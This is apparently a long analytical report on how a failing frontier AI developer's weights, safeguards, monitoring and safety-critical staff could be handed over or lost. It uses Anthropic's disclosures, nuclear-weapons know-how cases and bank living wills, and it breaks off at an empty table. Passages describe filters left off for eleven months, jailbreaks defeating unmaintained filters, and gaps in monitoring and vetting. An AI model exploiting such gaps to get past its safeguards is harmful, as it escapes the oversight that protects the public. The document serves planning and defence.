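# Handling the assets, models and safety-critical staff of a failing frontier AI developer

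## What a failing frontier AI developer leaves behind and who decides what happens to it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It rents most of its computing capacity under multi-year contracts and relies heavily on investors' money to pay for them. When such a company runs out of money, somebody has to decide whether to sell its models, keep them in service, store them or delete them, and somebody has to pay to guard them until that decision takes effect.

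No leading AI developer has yet gone through insolvency, so the evidence on how such a failure would unfold comes from smaller AI companies, existing law and failures in other industries. The evidence on how a failure could begin is better, because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed its accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### What counts as failure

Failure here means any of three conditions. The developer cannot pay its debts as they fall due (cash-flow insolvency), it owes more than it owns (balance-sheet insolvency), or it is still solvent but spends more than it earns and cannot find funding for the next year.

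Directors who have lost their investors but still have cash may have months to look for a buyer, while a company that has missed a payroll or a computing bill may have days. US law does not require a company to be insolvent before it files for bankruptcy, so a board can file while the company still has money to keep the models secure.

The balance-sheet test is a poor guide to an AI developer's solvency. A thriving developer can report an enormous loss. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of that came from convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable because investors valued the company more highly, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Contracts for computing capacity not yet delivered mostly stay off the balance sheet, so a developer can also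 look solvent until it receives bills it will never be able to pay.

### What remains

A failed developer would leave behind the following:

- Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and unreleased checkpoints, which are saved versions that the developer has not put into service. Whoever holds a copy can run or alter the model, and an unreleased version may lack finished protections.
- Training code and data. With these and enough chips, a buyer or a thief could rebuild the model or train a stronger one.
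- Chips and computing contracts. Monitoring software needs computing capacity just as the models do, so a supplier that cuts off a customer may stop both.
- Safeguards: the filters, monitoring, access checks and response teams that limit misuse and misbehaviour of a deployed model. They work only as long as somebody updates them and answers the alarms.
- Customer data. Conversations and uploaded files contain private and commercial secrets, and records of past abuse help response teams to recognise it when it returns.
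- Staff, above all the safety-critical staff, without whom nobody can reliably secure, monitor, correct or shut down the models. Part of what they know exists in no document.

Several of these are hard to protect even in a rich company. Anthropic warned investors that hackers, foreign states or its own insiders might gain access to its models and users' data, and that some might seek jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic also acknowledged that people may circumvent its classifiers and monitoring systems, that these may fall out of date, and that staff may accidentally disable them. Layoffs and unpaid invoices would presumably make each of these problems more likely.

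A well-funded developer can also afford to turn away customers who break its terms of service, while one that is running out of cash has a reason to look less closely at them. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that such customers accounted for 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

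Legal claims against a developer also survive its failure. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. After a bankruptcy, victims would have to claim against the estate (the company's property, held for its creditors) alongside banks and chip suppliers.

### Anthropic's commitments and the money to meet them

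Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of spending commitments, almost all for computing, in the version of its share prospectus filed on 2 November 2026. About $69.8 billion of that falls due within the twelve months after 30 September, according to *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Eight days later the company raised these figures to $900.9 billion and $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

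Against this, Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could draw on a $14.8 billion credit line. These figures are from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). The company then raised about $105 billion before fees through its November share sale and a concurrent private placement, based on the proceeds reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026), excluding the founders' own sales.

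Anthropic's cash, investments and new capital total about $237 billion, more than three times its computing bill for the coming year. The later years are harder to fund. About $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, which implies an average of some $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. Revenue at the third-quarter pace would bring in $68 billion a year, which must also cover staff and other costs.

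The danger is that revenue can fall quickly while costs stay fixed. Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, so most of its income depends on how much customers use. Muppidi and Hirsch noted in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue and that many customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time. Yet Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if demand levels off, it finds out long after it has committed to the capacity.

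In a September draft of its prospectus, when its commitments totaled $518 billion, Anthropic said it could not cancel about 80% of them or would have to pay regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. On its Google contract, the company said, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." By contrast, Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX from 2027 on 90 days' notice. Of the later total of $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which leaves more than $680 billion that is not.

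These terms matter for safety because they limit how far a developer in trouble could shrink. Serving customers is cheap compared with research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, while most of its computing went to training, research and internal use. On those numbers, a developer could make money by keeping its existing models in service, with their safeguards, and training no new ones, but not while it still owed suppliers for capacity it had stopped using. It would need the suppliers' consent to smaller contracts, or a bankruptcy court's permission to abandon the contracts.

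A developer could also get into trouble because of its partners' finances. Anthropic warned that it might not receive the computing capacity it has contracted for if its partners fail to raise the money to buy chips. A developer in that position would lose the means of earning revenue even if it had not misjudged its own customers.

### OpenAI's dependence on new funding

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has not published accounts of this kind, so its figures come from press reports of investor presentations and deserve somewhat less confidence. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI planned to spend $856 billion on computing and projected that its total spending would exceed its income by $278 billion, a shortfall known as cash burn. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects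 cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relayed that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Financial Times, which counted stock-based pay, put the loss at $13.5 billion for the latest quarter. OpenAI thus lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about three cents in the same period.

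OpenAI has to fill that gap with outside money. Investors committed $122 billion in March 2026 but became more hesitant late in the year. In November, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* described a new round that raised half of the $30 billion OpenAI had first sought. The Financial Times later reported, as summarised by Sky News Arabia (2026), that OpenAI was struggling to close a round of up to $20 billion and had postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027. It was also reportedly considering debt, which could be expensive because it has no rating from the major credit agencies. Even so, the March commitments alone exceed the $85 billion that OpenAI expects to burn over 2026 and 2027, a forecast that assumes revenue triples to $105 billion in 2027.

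### Two readings of the same accounts

Sceptics say AI developers have to keep growing extraordinarily fast. According to Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment*, the investor Michael Burry calculated that Anthropic's revenue must rise by at least 11.6% a month through 2027, doubling about every six months, for the company to meet its commitments. Revenue grew faster than that between the second and third quarters, by the equivalent of about 13.6% a month. But the equivalent rate one quarter earlier was about 35%, and another slowdown of that size would leave growth far below Burry's minimum. Anthropic may also find it harder to raise more money, because its shares had slipped just below their offer price by 25 November.

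Optimists point to Anthropic's cash. The newsletter thezvi pointed out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June, still had $131 billion of it, and made an operating profit in the second quarter. It also noted that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, which means the rating agency sees some risk of default but no imminent one. Anthropic itself expects its resources to last for at least twelve months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) says the company will have no trouble paying if its exponential growth continues, but could struggle if demand for its products nears saturation.

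The optimists have the stronger case for 2027, but nobody can settle the question for 2029. Neither reading describes a company that is failing now. The accounts do show a plausible path to failure, in which revenue growth slows and investors put in less money while fixed costs continue.

On that path, several companies would probably be in difficulty together. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, and Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, made this point about OpenAI in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. Singh argues that because chips serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, the damage would spread to lenders. If a large developer gets into financial trouble, demand for chips drops, the collateral loses value and lenders lose money. Other developers and the large cloud providers are best able to take over a failed developer's models safely,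 but they might be short of money at the same time.

### Who decides, and when

While a developer can pay its bills, its board of directors decides what happens to its assets. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual. According to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of its directors, and the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That ought to let the board accept a lower bid from a buyer who can keep the safeguards running. The board has less freedom to do this as money runs short, because under Delaware law creditors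 of an insolvent company can sue its directors on the company's behalf, and directors who took the lower price would have to defend that decision.

Once the developer misses a payment or breaks a loan condition, its lenders and suppliers can decide whether to grant more time, demand changes or reclaim what secures their loans. A secured creditor, which has a claim on particular assets, looks first to those assets for repayment. In one of Anthropic's chip leases, for example, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic under a $63 billion deal. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom makes up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). If $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $20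 billion, Broadcom pays $9 billion and the financiers lose the remaining $11 billion. Both want a quick sale at a good price, and neither has a financial reason to care which models or monitoring systems the machines were running.

The cloud providers' position is more complicated because Amazon and Google own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, supply much of its computing power, resell its models and compete with it. In a crisis, each might rescue the company, press it for payment or bid for its models, and an outsider could not easily predict which.

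A bankruptcy filing moves the decision to court. Creditors must generally stop trying to collect their debts on their own. In Chapter 11, the US procedure for reorganisation, the existing managers usually stay but need a judge's approval for major steps such as selling the weights. In Chapter 7, the liquidation procedure, a trustee replaces them. Both procedures exist to get value for creditors, and US bankruptcy law has no specific instructions for judges or trustees on dangerous AI models.

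Governments have no fixed place in this order. They may intervene before or after a filing by blocking a foreign buyer, offering a loan or taking control, if they have the legal power and act in time, but it is doubtful that they would. Singh does not expect the US government to rescue OpenAI, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, has written that the company should be allowed to fail if it makes mistakes it cannot repair.

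Whoever makes the decision has four options. In a private deal, the developer sells itself, merges, or licenses its technology to a larger company that also hires its key people, without court involvement. In bankruptcy, a court supervises the sale or reorganisation of the business. In a government-led rescue, the state lends money, appoints an administrator or takes ownership. In a closure, the developer or a trustee ends the service and then deletes the weights, stores them or gives them to someone else. A single failure can involve several of these. For example, a board might look for a private buyer, find none and file for bankruptcy when the developer has less cash than it did when the search began.

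## The knowledge needed to run a frontier model safely

A buyer, trustee or government that takes over a failed developer's models can run them at full capability once it has the weights and enough chips, but running them safely takes knowledge that the transferred files may not include.

MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), calls knowledge explicit when people can put it into words or symbols, so that others can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can, such as how to ride a bicycle. Staff at a failing developer can still write down some of their tacit knowledge. In an afternoon, an engineer can record why a filter has an odd exception, but probably not everything that makes a strange log entry look suspicious. A developer also depends on outsiders, such as testers and cloud providers, whose cooperation may end with the company.

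### What the safety work consists of

Seven tasks keep a deployed model safe, and the knowledge for each is spread across several places. The last column of this table is largely inferred, because it covers knowledge that companies have not written down and so cannot publish.

| Task | In code | In documents | In outside relationships | Mostly in people's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters and their thresholds | The filter, its current setting, the rules that send traffic through it | Policy on forbidden uses, test results | Specialists who supply examples of dangerous requests | Why the setting is where it is |
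| Monitoring and account bans | Detection rules, logs, ban lists | Case files on known abusers | Police, other developers, people who report abuse | How to recognise a banned group behind new accounts |
| Trusted-access checks | The list of approved accounts | Approval criteria, contracts | Approved partners, vetting firms | Which approvals were doubtful |
| Security of the weights | Encryption, access controls, alarms | Security plans, mostly confidential | Cloud providers, security firms | Which controls have known gaps |
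| Dangerous-capability tests | Test questions and the software that runs them | System cards, risk reports | Government institutes, independent testers | Whether a low score means a weak model or a bad test |
| Incident response | Alerts, off-switches | Procedures, contact lists | People who send tips, cloud providers | What to shut off first, and who may decide |
| Rollback | Older models and settings | Release notes | Customers and cloud providers that run the model | Which older version is safe, and what would break |

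Developers' public policies contain only a small part of this knowledge. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models and eleven describe security for the weights, but only seven commit to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. The policies set goals and thresholds but lack the detail needed to run a response team. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many labs disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for outsiders to verify their claims. Its example of better practice is aviation, where software makers must keep traceable records throughout a program's life.

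A buyer would also see internal documents, which are presumably more complete. Anthropic's 2026 publications give some idea of how reliable even those documents are.

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document it published about their tests and protections, describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available to the public and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. A buyer who received the weights without those safeguards would therefore hold something closer to Mythos.

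The filters also depend on other models. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* reported that when the filters detect a risky request to Fable 5, the version released in June, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A buyer of Fable alone would have to find a substitute or refuse such requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

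Filter settings change after release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had deliberately made the filters too cautious and would refine them to reduce false alarms. Within days it also revised a separate safeguard that limits the model's help with developing frontier AI, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A buyer can see the current settings in the code, but not the complaints and attacks that led to them.

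Even a developer's own staff can be wrong about whether their filters are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no records that might have alerted anyone. In its previous risk report, in February, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

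A buyer who took over the company in March 2026 and kept every file and employee would still have believed that the filters were on. Keeping the team together therefore doesn't guarantee that a buyer will know whether the safeguards are working. Anthropic reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said that discovering the fault made it more likely that others of this kind existed.

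Some monitoring involves no software. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" alongside automatic checks on coding sessions and proposed code changes. Presumably this means employees who use the models all day notice when one behaves oddly. Nobody can sell this kind of monitoring, and a developer loses some of it whenever it lays off staff.

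Response teams also track abusers over months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, identifies tracked actors by the company's own labels, called Generative Threat Groups. A buyer who acquired these labels but neither the case files nor the investigators would have little chance of recognizing the same people when they return.

Trusted access has a similar weakness. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted partners, and it let everyone with access to the first version upgrade to Mythos 5, so a single approval can give access to a series of stronger models. The approval is only as reliable as whoever did the vetting, and a buyer who takes over the access list would be relying on the same vetting, including any mistakes in it. Outside vendors vetted the 50,000 contractors, and Anthropic found that many of those vendors could not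 have screened out people seeking chemical or biological weapons.

Securing the weights is the hardest of these tasks to judge from outside, for good reason. Anthropic's February report covers the subject in about two pages of an appendix, and the company completely redacted another appendix. In another 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it withholds text that could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, but lets its technical staff and some outside reviewers read the full version. A serious buyer would also need the full versions, and the seller would have to decide how many bidders could see them.

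Outside organisations do some of the testing for dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, contributed to one of Fable 5's biology tests. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, then wrote a second review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and with internet access. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that evaluation was the immediate cause of many of the changes in the August report, including a higher rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. These arrangements depend on trust and on access to staff who can answer questions, and a bankruptcy trustee would have to rebuild both.

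Models also score so highly on Anthropic's clearest tests that the tests no longer register improvements, so more depends on judgement. In August Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", although senior staff had argued on both sides and the company thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The written record also has errors. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card that rated one risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. A newcomer would have had trouble telling which was right.

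Incident response depends on people who can act quickly. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an API key (a code that lets software use a model) and were using models without permission. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and, the same day, closed the gap, which had been open for several weeks. A company in liquidation might not have had any staff checking for such reports.

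Rollback, returning to an earlier model or settings, only works if someone has kept the earlier version usable. A trustee trying to save money might retire Opus 4.8 as outdated without realising that Fable 5's safeguards send risky requests to it.

### A buyer with the weights and the filter but no team

Suppose a software company buys a model like Fable from a bankrupt developer's estate. It receives the weights, the misuse filter at its current setting and enough chips to run both, but no staff, logs or lists of banned or approved accounts. It then opens the service to the public and handles a million sessions a day.

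In the first week the model works as well as it ever did, so nothing looks wrong. The buyer can check that the filter stops an obviously dangerous request on the main website, but it cannot be sure that every other route to the model passes through the filter. Anthropic's staff missed a gap of this kind for eleven months. The buyer also cannot recognise returning abusers, and it must either shut out the old trusted partners or vet them from scratch. If the filter intervenes in 5% of a million daily sessions, the upper limit of Anthropic's early figure, it produces 50,000 interventions a day, and the buyer does not know which few to investigate.

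During the first month, customers complain that the filter blocks harmless requests. The buyer can make it less sensitive, but does not know which attacks the old setting blocked. It cannot rely on the developer's safety analysis either. Developers can set out such an analysis as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in particular circumstances. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example in which an AI assistant flags suspected violations to a member of staff. It also allows for only a year of expected improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Past those limits, the developer must prepare a new case. The buyer lacks this member of staff from the first day, so the argument fails even though the model has not changed.

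When someone publishes a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the filter, an experienced team would reproduce the attack, collect variations on it, retrain the filter and check that the new version did not block too many harmless requests. It would also search past traffic for earlier uses of the attack and ban the accounts responsible. A buyer that has the finished filter, but not the examples that trained it or the people who know how to produce more, can make the filter so strict that honest customers leave, restrict the service to customers it has vetted, or switch the model off. In a May 2025 report on the safeguards it calls ASL-3, Anthropic required protections to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and planned to monitor and improve them continuously. A filter that nobody updates would eventually fall below that standard.

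The buyer would not automatically take on the developer's promises either. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has committed to keep at least its ASL-3 filters, access controls and security for models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do. This commitment is voluntary, so a new owner could drop it unless the sale contract or a regulator required the owner to keep it.

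Another frontier developer would do much better because it could put the model behind its own filters and have its own investigators watch the traffic. It would lack only the knowledge specific to this model. Any buyer can also keep the weights offline, which requires good security but no misuse filter, until it has hired a team. The main worry is a buyer that has borrowed to pay for the model and needs revenue from it immediately.

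### Whether the know-how can change hands

J. Hallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that a lab's most valuable knowledge cannot be seized. Hallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, was writing about government coercion, but a trustee or buyer would face the same difficulty. There is no recipe for a leading model. Training runs succeed or fail for reasons that staff often cannot explain, and results depend on a few specific researchers and how they work together. A rival lab could use confiscated chips immediately, but much of the best know-how is tacit and stays with the people who have it. In Hallard's scenario, when three or four key people leave within a month, the whole company slows down because their successors have to learn fragile systems without a guide.

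Hallard's main real example is Meta, which hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up with the leaders. That suggests hiring stars is not enough, though Meta may have had other problems. Most of the rest of the argument is an insider's thought experiment. Hallard is also interested in how a lab stays at the frontier, which is harder than a trustee's task of keeping finished models secure and supervised. The point about fragile systems still applies to a trustee, and Anthropic's forgotten flag is a good example of such a system.

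Hallard also raises the best objection to this argument. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research, and the more it succeeds, the less it depends on people who can quit. A lab in which 15 executives oversee automated research would be far easier to take over than one with 200 irreplaceable researchers. Hallard expects support and operations jobs to shrink first and software engineering next, but leaves open whether models can replace core researchers and alignment teams.

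Evidence from 2026 partly supports the objection. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems, and that this made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Hallard notes that most of the daily work at a frontier lab is software development, so a better coding model helps staff build its successor sooner. But if the model writes most of the code and research is still less than twice as fast, much of the work must depend on something else. A buyer could presumably manage with fewer programmers than the developer needed, but it would still need people to set the direction of the work and notice when the model's answers are wrong.

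Anthropic's investigation of the missing filters divided the work in much the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent in the affected period, which no human team could have done, and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic traced 757 of these to its own teams and 378 to exercises in which testers deliberately attack a model. Staff then read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random. Claude did nearly all of the reading, but without records of who had been running which exercise, staff would have had no explanation for more than a thousand of the flagged conversations.

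Whether a buyer acquires this kind of knowledge depends on where it is stored. General skill in coding or security is in the model's weights, so a buyer of the weights gets it too. Knowledge of one company's systems is mostly in its archive of messages, code reviews and incident reports. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to check a draft of the August risk report, it gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Within 24 minutes the model had produced criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair, including that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. A buyer with both the model and the archive could ask the model why a filter has its present setting and might well get a useful answer, but a buyer with only the weights would have no archive for the model to search.

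The archive may also be what a seller is most inclined to withhold or destroy, because it contains personal data, trade secrets and evidence that could be used in lawsuits. The buyer would also need enough computing capacity to run a strong model over it, and the most useful model might not be fully tested. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but has not gone through full pre-release testing. A buyer who relied on Claude to explain and check Claude's safeguards would have no independent opinion. This conflict of interest is noted at the start of Mythos 5's own review.

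Automation therefore helps a handover a great deal if the records go with the model, and rather little if they do not.

### What lost know-how has cost in other fields

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a US nuclear warhead carried on submarines. The US made it in the 1980s and closed the production facilities in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. By then the agency had few records of how to make it, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO).

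NNSA knew that this was one of its biggest risks. It planned to build a new plant with two years for practice, do trial runs in a surviving pilot plant, and research a substitute. The new plant opened about a year late. After 2003, NNSA moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes and restored only part of the work. It shelved the substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In March 2007 it discovered problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was a year late.

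GAO put the cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant and its technicians on standby. The total was small compared with the roughly $2.9 billion NNSA then estimated for the whole programme. The delay was a bigger problem, because the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

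The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a Los Alamos National Laboratory article, reports that the technical problem arose because engineers rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from historical records and got a purer material than the original. The warhead turned out to need the impurity. Someone who takes over an AI filter could make the same mistake by removing an odd-looking rule that was blocking something important.

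The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputed that lost expertise was to blame, arguing that GAO had documented terrible management, not a shortage of technical skill. GAO's findings partly support this, because it concluded that NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost by carrying out its plan. But NNSA needed the plan only because the knowledge had gone. In answers published by the Center, NNSA acknowledged that retirements had made the restart harder, and said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The $69 million is best read as the cost of both losing the know-how and managing its recovery badly.

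Good records can survive even an abrupt closure. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made plutonium cores for warheads from 1952 until 1989, when it shut after a raid by federal agents. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), the plant's staff had documented everything, and the boxes of records went into a vault and were nearly forgotten. The laboratory says the records now help it make better decisions. The workers had kept them as part of the job for decades, so an AI developer that starts writing things down in its last week will not get the same result.

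In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the original work. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories and studied how the bomb had spread from country to country.

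The most striking evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on that project. American designers in the 1990s had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that they still needed human judgement. No more than a few dozen of these designers were fully experienced.

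Part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The paper also gives three reasons for caution: latecomers know roughly how hard the task is, they can borrow skills from related fields such as civilian nuclear power, and they may find a simpler route to a crude weapon. A buyer of an AI model has similar advantages. It knows that effective filters are possible, it can hire from other developers, and it may settle for a crude filter that blocks too much.

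The comparison with AI fails on the point that matters most for safety, which is how losing knowledge affects the danger. Bombs become harder to build when the people who know how to build them are gone, so the danger falls. But an AI model works just as well after its team has left, and the danger grows because the ability to control how people use it is lost.

Knowledge about AI safeguards also goes out of date faster. Fogbank needed the same impurity in 2007 as in the 1980s, but attackers keep finding new ways past a filter, so even a perfect manual would soon need revising. In other respects, a failed AI developer's position is easier. Engineers can test a changed filter on old traffic without building a factory, and they can use models to search the archive. The people who know the systems would still be in mid-career instead of long retired. As Hallard notes, the absence of non-compete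 agreements in California lets researchers move freely between labs, so they can easily leave a failing developer or be hired by its buyer.

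## Planning for failure and securing the models when money runs short

A developer that waits until its last month of cash to list its models, contracts and key staff will probably do it badly. US law makes large banks do this work while they are healthy, by filing a resolution plan, often called a living will, that sets out how the company could fail in an orderly way. AI developers could borrow much of the content of these plans.

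### What a bank's plan contains

After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, Congress required large financial companies to file resolution plans with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. According to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, published in July 2025, 79 companies had to file them. Each plan has to show how the company could go through ordinary bankruptcy without seriously harming the financial system.

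The agencies' guidance for the eight largest US banks, published on GovInfo, covers capital, liquidity, governance, operations, derivatives and how easily the bank's parts can be separated. The agencies can reject a plan that handles these subjects badly, although the guidance is not law. Under all eight banks' plans, only the parent company would enter bankruptcy, while the subsidiaries that serve customers would receive new capital and stay open.

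This works only if the parent files for bankruptcy while it still has money. Each bank estimates the cash and easily sold assets that its subsidiaries would need after the filing, and it should file before its holdings drop below that figure. Playbooks set out what the board must do at each stage of distress, by when, and who is responsible. They also cover conflicts of interest, any policy for retaining employees, and what to tell staff and the authorities. The triggers must come early enough to leave time to draft the court papers.

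A separate FDIC rule applies to the insured bank itself. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Redline current regulation 360.10 and resolution planning rule text* shows the FDIC's proposed 2026 changes against the existing wording. Under the existing rule, a bank must identify the services it needs from day to day, who provides them and which ones its failure might interrupt. It must also identify its key personnel and recommend how to retain them. People can count as key because of what they know, even if they work for another company. The rule also bars large banks from relying on a sale over the weekend they fail.

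### What regulators have faulted

Both agencies review the plans. If their boards agree that a weakness could make a plan unworkable, they call it a deficiency, and the company generally has 90 days to fix it. They call a lesser weakness a shortcoming, and the company can usually wait until its next plan to fix it.

GAO counted 20 deficiencies in resolution plans filed from 2013 to 2023, 18 of them in five plans from 2015. Most weaknesses concerned liquidity and operations. The Federal Reserve and FDIC criticised the 2015 plans' triggers, forecasts of capital and liquidity, and mapping of shared services, according to Moore & Van Allen's *FRB and FDIC Cast a Critical Eye on Resolution Plans*. Some plans filed in 2021 were too optimistic about the money and outside help that would be available. An AI developer could easily make the same mistakes, for instance by counting on an investor who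 then backs out.

Regulators now find much less to criticise in banks' resolution plans. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports that the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones. Sanneh's *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (2026) reports that in September the agencies doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible but recorded no deficiency in it. Some of the improvement is probably real. Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar* describes exercises in which the largest banks showed they could speed up asset sales and draw on backup funding. But none of the eight has had to carry out its plan, and the agencies' own guidance refers to untested strategies.

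Some regulators also think the plans require the wrong things. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and a member of the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the May letters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026). He has also complained that the FDIC's rule for insured banks seems to shift the agency's responsibilities onto the banks.

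In June 2026 the FDIC proposed dropping more than half of what that rule requires. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), banks would no longer have to devise a failure scenario and a strategy for it. Travis Hill, now the FDIC's chairman, argued in 2023 that the agency and the bidders decide how to resolve a regional bank, whatever the bank wrote beforehand. Banks would still supply facts, such as a map of their computer systems, their daily cutoff time for processing payments, and the contracts that let a supplier leave or raise its prices if the bank becomes insolvent.

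An AI developer should probably put such facts first too, because they are useful however the company fails. But the FDIC can do without the banks' strategies because it has the staff to write its own and the legal power to take over a failed bank. No US agency has that role for AI developers, so a developer that left the strategy to the authorities might end up without one.

### The same plan for an AI developer

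Most parts of a bank's plan for failure have a counterpart at an AI developer, and the developer could test each one before getting into trouble.

| In a bank's plan | In an AI developer's plan | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
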